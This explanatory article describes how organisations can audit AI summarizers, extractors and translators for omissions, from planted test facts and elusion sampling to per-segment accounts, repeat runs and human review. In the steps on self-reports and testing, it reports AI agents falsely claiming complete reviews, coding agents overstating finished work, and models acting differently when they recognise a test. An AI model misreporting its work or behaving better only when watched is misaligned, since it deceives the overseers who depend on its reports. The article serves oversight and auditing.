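Historians also use testimony as evidence, and a short summary may lose its most important details. In a 2025 study in the journal *Rethinking History*, Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, examined how ChatGPT summarized testimonies that Holocaust survivors had recorded in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut in 1995.

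Luisa D., a survivor who was seven years old, described how her mother cut her own finger so that a dying child could drink a few drops of blood, hoping that even "the faintest trace of moisture" would help. ChatGPT's summary left this out, according to the publisher's press release, Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*. Burzlaff concludes that ChatGPT "essentially ignored" how much the survivors had suffered emotionally.

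A summary could accurately report that the family had nothing to drink and still leave out what the mother did. Burzlaff noticed the gap because he knew the testimony well. A student using ChatGPT to choose among hundreds of recordings would not know it well enough to notice.

This is a case study by one scholar and gives no rate, so it can't show whether ChatGPT usually omits such details or whether this example stood out because it was so painful. The cause is also uncertain. Training that discourages graphic content might have led the model to avoid the blood. Or the model might be poor at identifying important details, and so have treated the act as one incident among many and kept the dates, places and family relationships that appear in most biographies. Even a careful human summarizer would have to leave out much of a long interview.

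Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by comparing, across many testimonies, how often the model keeps painful details with how often it keeps equally important ones that aren't painful, such as a stranger hiding a child or a family's reunion. They could also ask the model directly what the mother did, which would show whether it had received the passage and would repeat it.

Burzlaff also argues that an AI system that fails on suffering as extreme as the Holocaust will distort subtler histories too. That depends on why the system fails. If it was trained to be cautious about graphic suffering, it might do much better with the history of a trade union or a tax dispute. If it is poor at identifying important details, his prediction is more convincing, because those details may be even less obvious in subtler histories.

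He also says that AI systems "excel at coherence but falter at contradiction", a criticism that applies directly to courts. Survivors sometimes contradict themselves, and historians study those contradictions for what they reveal about memory and trauma. Lawyers look for contradictions to test whether a witness is reliable. If a witness first says that the attacker wore a red coat and later says it was blue, a summary that mentions only the blue coat contains nothing the witness didn't say, but it hides the contradiction that the defence would most want to ask about.

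## How can an organisation audit a system it already uses?

An organisation can plant known facts in test documents, sample what the system left out, require the system to account for every part of the source, repeat the work, and send doubtful cases to a person who has the source open. Each step can reveal omissions that the others miss. Researchers tested most of these steps separately in 2025 and 2026, often on related tasks such as reviewing code or screening research papers, but tests of the whole sequence are hard to find.

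### Step 1: Plant known facts

The auditor copies some ordinary documents, adds a known statement to each, runs the system as usual and counts how many statements survive.

To test for selective omission, the auditor needs matched pairs. In witness statements like the shopkeeper's, half of the copies could say that the taller man had an anchor tattooed on his neck, and the other half could say it was a naked woman. Both details are equally useful for identifying him. Suppose the system keeps the tattoo's description in 90 of 100 statements with the anchor and 70 of 100 with the naked woman. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

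The auditor should also vary where the statements appear, because one planted fact in one place is too little evidence. *Sequential-NIAH* (2025) tested whether models could find several inserted facts in a long text. Moving the facts by no more than two sentences changed each model's average accuracy by three points or less, but results on individual texts stayed consistent only 57% to 68% of the time. Some of that inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs, and the models tested are now old.

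A planted statement should match the document's subject and usual line length, as the insertions by Tong and colleagues did, because one that looks out of place will make the system seem better than it is.

The planted statement must also be one that the system would report if it read it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted defects in sets of files, including software, a team's backlog and mathematical proofs. They first checked that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and stopped once they removed it. In the main test, AI agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Someone auditing summaries could similarly plant the statement in a very short document first and check that the summary includes it.

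The auditor should plant the statement in the original file, including in footnotes, text boxes and scanned pages, so that the test also covers the extractor that reads the file. Afterwards, the auditor must delete every test copy so that invented details, such as a tattoo, don't end up in a police record.

A model may behave better than usual if it recognizes that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to check whether it does. Researchers can search the model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested, or ask the model to distinguish test material from real material. An auditor could do the same with planted and untouched documents. If the model can't tell them apart, the test is probably realistic enough. The absence of remarks in its reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model may recognize a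 test without mentioning it.

Planted facts reveal only the kinds of omission the auditor thought to test for. The case for using matched neutral and sensitive pairs rests on reasoning rather than a published test, although Rickman applied the same logic to gender-swapped care notes.

### Step 2: Sample what the system left out

To find out what the system drops from real documents, an auditor can borrow the elusion test from lawyers, who often have to search huge collections of emails and files for anything relevant to a case. The lawyers read a random sample of the documents that the search rejected and count how many were relevant.

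The test exists because people judge their own searches badly. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents but were finding about 20%.

Suppose a system keeps 1,000 relevant documents and discards 50,000. A reviewer reads 1,000 randomly chosen discards and finds five relevant ones:

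- elusion rate = 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%
- relevant documents missed = 0.5% × 50,000 = 250
- recall = 1,000 / (1,000 + 250) = 80%

Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, while recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system finds. If the discard pile is huge, even a low elusion rate can mean that the system missed a large share of the relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the document-review company Relativity, warn against the common mistake of assuming that an elusion rate of 0.5% means a recall of 99.5%.

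Recall can also be high when the elusion rate is relatively high. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded papers and found seven that belonged in the review. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, the estimated elusion rate was 4.5%, nine times the rate in the example above. But recall was about 98.6%, because the review had kept 1,522 papers and only 469 exclusions remained unchecked.

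The 80% recall estimate is rough because it is based on only five misses. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, which means between 81 and 582 missed documents and a recall between 63% and 92%. An auditor who reports only the 80% makes the result look far more certain than it is.

If the sample contains no relevant documents, the auditor can use the rule of three. When the true elusion rate is p, the chance that a random sample of n discards contains no misses is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/n. For a clean sample of 1,000:

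- highest likely elusion rate = 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%
- most documents likely missed = 0.3% × 50,000 = 150
- lowest likely recall = 1,000 / (1,000 + 150) = 87%

Even if the reviewer finds no relevant discards in a sample of this size, the result can't show that recall is above 87%. To show that recall is at least 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 2,850 discards without finding a relevant one.

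In the US case *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, one company sampled 2,397 of 590,706 rejected documents and found two relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. The elusion rate, which is the share of rejected documents that are relevant, was therefore below 0.1%. Across all the rejected documents, that is still an estimated 490 missed, with a range from about 60 to 1,780. The sample was near the top of the typical range of 1,000 to 2,400 documents given in a summary by the law firm Sidley.

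The auditor should sample the kept documents too. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. If only 700 of the 1,000 kept documents were relevant, recall in the example would be 700/950, or 74%.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) applied a similar check to nine years of Texas police crash reports. The researchers had used a word search to find reports of harm to pregnant women and fetuses. They reviewed 42 possible misses and confirmed 14, which implied about 148 missed cases statewide and a recall of 97.3% for the search.

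A summarizer doesn't produce a set of discarded items, but an auditor can create one by splitting the source into sentences and removing those that the summary covers. A reviewer then reads a random sample of the remaining sentences and decides which belonged in the summary. This would help with a detector such as *OmitEHR*, whose reviewers saw only its highest-ranked candidates. This adaptation is based on reasoning alone. As with the retention gap, the auditor should spread the sample over many documents.

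An elusion test estimates how much is missing but is a poor way to find a particular document. If the 50,000 discards include one confession, a sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance of containing it.

### Step 3: Require an account of every segment

The next step is to have the system record what it did with each part of the source. An ordinary program first divides the document into numbered segments. The system then returns its normal output and a list that labels each segment as used, left out as minor, unreadable or declined. It must quote the matching words from the output for each used segment and give a reason for each of the others.

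For part of the shopkeeper's statement, an honest account of the silent translation would look like this:

| Segment | Label | Matching words or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Two men had a boy pinned against the shelter | Used | "Two men had a boy pinned against the shelter" |
| 5. The taller one called him a filthy gypsy bastard | Declined | Ethnic insult |
| 6. He said he would burn his family out | Declined | Threat of violence |
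| 7. Then he punched him in the face | Used | "Then the taller one punched him in the face" |

The segments should be clauses rather than sentences. The boy, the insult and the threat are all in one sentence in the original, so a system that kept only the first clause could mark the whole sentence as used.

A program can check that every segment number appears once and that every quotation is in the output, then send any segment marked unreadable or declined to a person. If the list stops at segment 400 of 900, the system probably stopped reading or writing early. The list can't show text that the file extractor lost before the segments were numbered, and a matching quotation doesn't prove that the output's wording is as strong as the original's.

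The main weakness is that the system may fill in the list wrongly. Published tests of this exact format are hard to find, but tests of other self-reports are discouraging. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files and describe how they had scoped the review. The researchers checked these reports against logs of what each model had read. They counted a file as read if the model had seen a single line unique to it.

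Even by that generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152, or about 20%. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. All the files fitted within the models' limits, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

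Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Instructing agents to share the reading with helper agents made complete reviews more common, but it did not make agents whose reviews were still incomplete more honest in their reports.

Smyth and colleagues designed their five scenarios to be demanding, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. Asking the model for a separate answer on each segment might also produce better reports than asking for a general statement, as separate verdicts did for the LLM judges that Fox and colleagues tested. But the model could just as easily mark every segment "used", whether or not it used them all, so the auditor should check its account against the output and any system logs.

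*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in programming. Of the roughly 340 false claims it identified, 110 overstated how complete the work was, which was the most common way of exaggerating success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place. These figures count only false claims, so they don't show how often agents' reports are wrong.

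Developers may be able to train models to report more honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method in which the model writes a second output after its answer, listing what it was supposed to do and whether it complied. The reward for this "confession" depends only on its honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the original answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that the trained model broke a rule and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a share of all test cases, including those where the model broke no rule, so the chance that a particular fault goes unreported would be higher.

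The method may work better for deliberate omissions than for accidental ones. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that models were more likely to give a wrong confession when they had been confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. A model that chose to drop the arson threat might therefore admit it, while one that skipped the line by accident might not know it had. The researchers also warn that a model may answer their questions honestly and still not mention a problem nobody asked about. A list covering every segment partly solves this, because the model is then asked about everything in the source.

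An organisation that asks a model to list omissions should also allow an empty list. *Padding to k* (2026) reports that openly available models add filler entries when the required format sets a minimum number, so a demand for "at least three omissions" may produce invented ones.

Checking the account in a new session may also help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model reviewed its work better in a fresh session than when reviewing it a second time in the same session. The fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review was not statistically significant, and the researchers withdrew an earlier claim that the fresh session came first in all three runs.

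### Step 4: Repeat the run and try another model

Running the same system twice can reveal omissions that happen by chance. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, had GPT-5.4 screen 1,131 research papers twice with the same instructions. Of the 316 papers that they later confirmed as eligible:

- both runs kept 247
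- only one run kept 29
- both runs missed 40

Each run found about 83% of the eligible papers, roughly the same as the human screeners. Keeping every paper that either run selected raises this to 87%. If the runs had made mistakes independently, they would have missed only about nine of the same papers. They both missed 40, so most of the misses had a shared cause, and many more runs might not find those papers.

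The true number of missed papers could be even higher, because the researchers confirmed eligibility only for papers that at least one of the main screening methods had kept and whose full text they could obtain.

Extraction varies between runs as well. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two runs of one model on 50 court judgments agreed on the legal issues with an F1 of 78.3%, compared with 88.1% for two human experts. The gap was larger for legal citations, at 73.2% for the model and 97.1% for the experts.

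Repeated runs find more items, but each additional run adds fewer new ones. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of a software library for possible security flaws. Together they produced 243 findings, but only 56 appeared in every scan. On average, three scans found about 76% of the total and five found 86%. These percentages overstate recall because they leave out any flaw that all ten scans missed.

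*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a similar benefit when checking for invented claims. One run of the checker caught 36% to 41% of the known cases, while three runs combined caught 71% to 80% but took three times as much computation. The researchers looked for hallucinations only in answers that at least one check had flagged, so the true detection rates may be lower. The gain may not be the same for omissions.

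Running a different model on the same documents may reveal what the first one habitually drops. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each filled in 384 fields from eight medical studies. Both were fully correct in 82% of the fields. Both were wrong in 15 fields and only partly right in another 28. If the two models gave the same answer in those fields, comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

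A second model from the same company is a poor choice for checking the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from one developer, or with the same underlying design, make more similar mistakes. It also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend as models become more capable. Both studies used questions with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for omissions. If it does, better models will omit less, but a second model will be less likely to notice what they do omit.

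The auditor should keep a fact that any run or model finds, at least until somebody has checked it, because a majority vote would delete a fact that only one model found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

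If the second model acts as a reviewer, its instructions must tell it to start from the source and check whether the output leaves anything out. One prompt that Fox and colleagues reproduce tells the reviewer to look for errors in each item in a medical note, and to pass the note if it finds none. A note that omits an allergy could pass, because the reviewer is told to check only the items that are in the note.

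### Step 5: Give flagged cases to a person with the source open

A person has to decide whether a flagged gap matters. The reviewer should see the flagged source segment in its original context, next to the output, because even doctors with access to the patient's record often overlook errors in AI drafts.

Many flags will be false alarms. In *OmitEHR*'s blinded review, both clinicians rejected 109 of the 250 candidates, and they disagreed about another 70. They usually rejected a candidate because the fact was too unimportant to include, not because the summary already covered it. Before the review starts, an organisation should therefore write down what its summaries must contain and decide who settles disagreements.

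The reviewer should also get some segments that no check flagged, without knowing which they are. This shows how often the earlier steps miss something, and whether the reviewer just agrees with every flag. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a similar approach for legal documents, in which reviewers first judge each document without seeing the system's decision, then look at the disagreements and log any change of mind.

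Checking everything by hand is impractical when a summary covers dozens of documents. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) proposes a map that places documents on similar topics close together and shows where each summary sentence belongs. In a worked example with 60 documents, the summary sentences clustered in one part of the map, far from a group of 26 documents about dark matter and high-speed jet engines, so a reviewer could see at once that the summary had left out a large topic. The map would be much less useful for finding a single missing sentence, and the example doesn't measure whether people catch more omissions with it.

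### Cost, and which steps suit which task

Human reading is likely to be the largest expense. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a Kansas case in which handling 322,524 documents cost about $792,000, or $2.45 each. At that rate, reading 1,000 discards would cost about $2,450 and reading all 50,000 about $123,000. These estimates are rough because the Kansas figure covers the whole process, not just reading.

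Automated checks are far cheaper, and *OmitEHR*'s cost only cents per summary. A second run roughly doubles the cost of using the system, which is trivial for a one-page letter but not for a million pages. The segment list makes every output longer, and for a short summary of a long file, the list could easily be longer than the summary. Tests with planted facts cost little to run, but somebody has to write believable pairs and confirm that both facts in each pair matter equally to the reader.

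The steps also suit some tasks better than others:

| Step | Extraction | Summarization | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant facts | Add whole records as well as single values | Choose facts that the reader would need | Use insults and threats with an agreed translation |
| Sample what was left out | The best fit, especially for choosing documents | Sample the sentences that the summary doesn't cover | Check randomly chosen source sentences, since little should be missing |
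| Account for every segment | Give a reason for every blank field | Useful for separating minor facts from declined ones | Treat "left out as minor" as an error |
| Repeat or change the model | A program can compare the lists | Less useful, because good summaries can differ | A bilingual reader or an alignment program must compare the versions |
| Human review | Check the page behind each disputed value | Use someone who knows what the reader needs | Use someone who reads both languages |

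An organisation with little money could require the segment list for every important document, and plant facts and sample omissions a few times a year. It should reserve repeat runs for documents where one missing line could do serious harm. Ahmadia and colleagues also advise retesting whenever the instructions, the model or the type of document changes, because earlier results may no longer apply.
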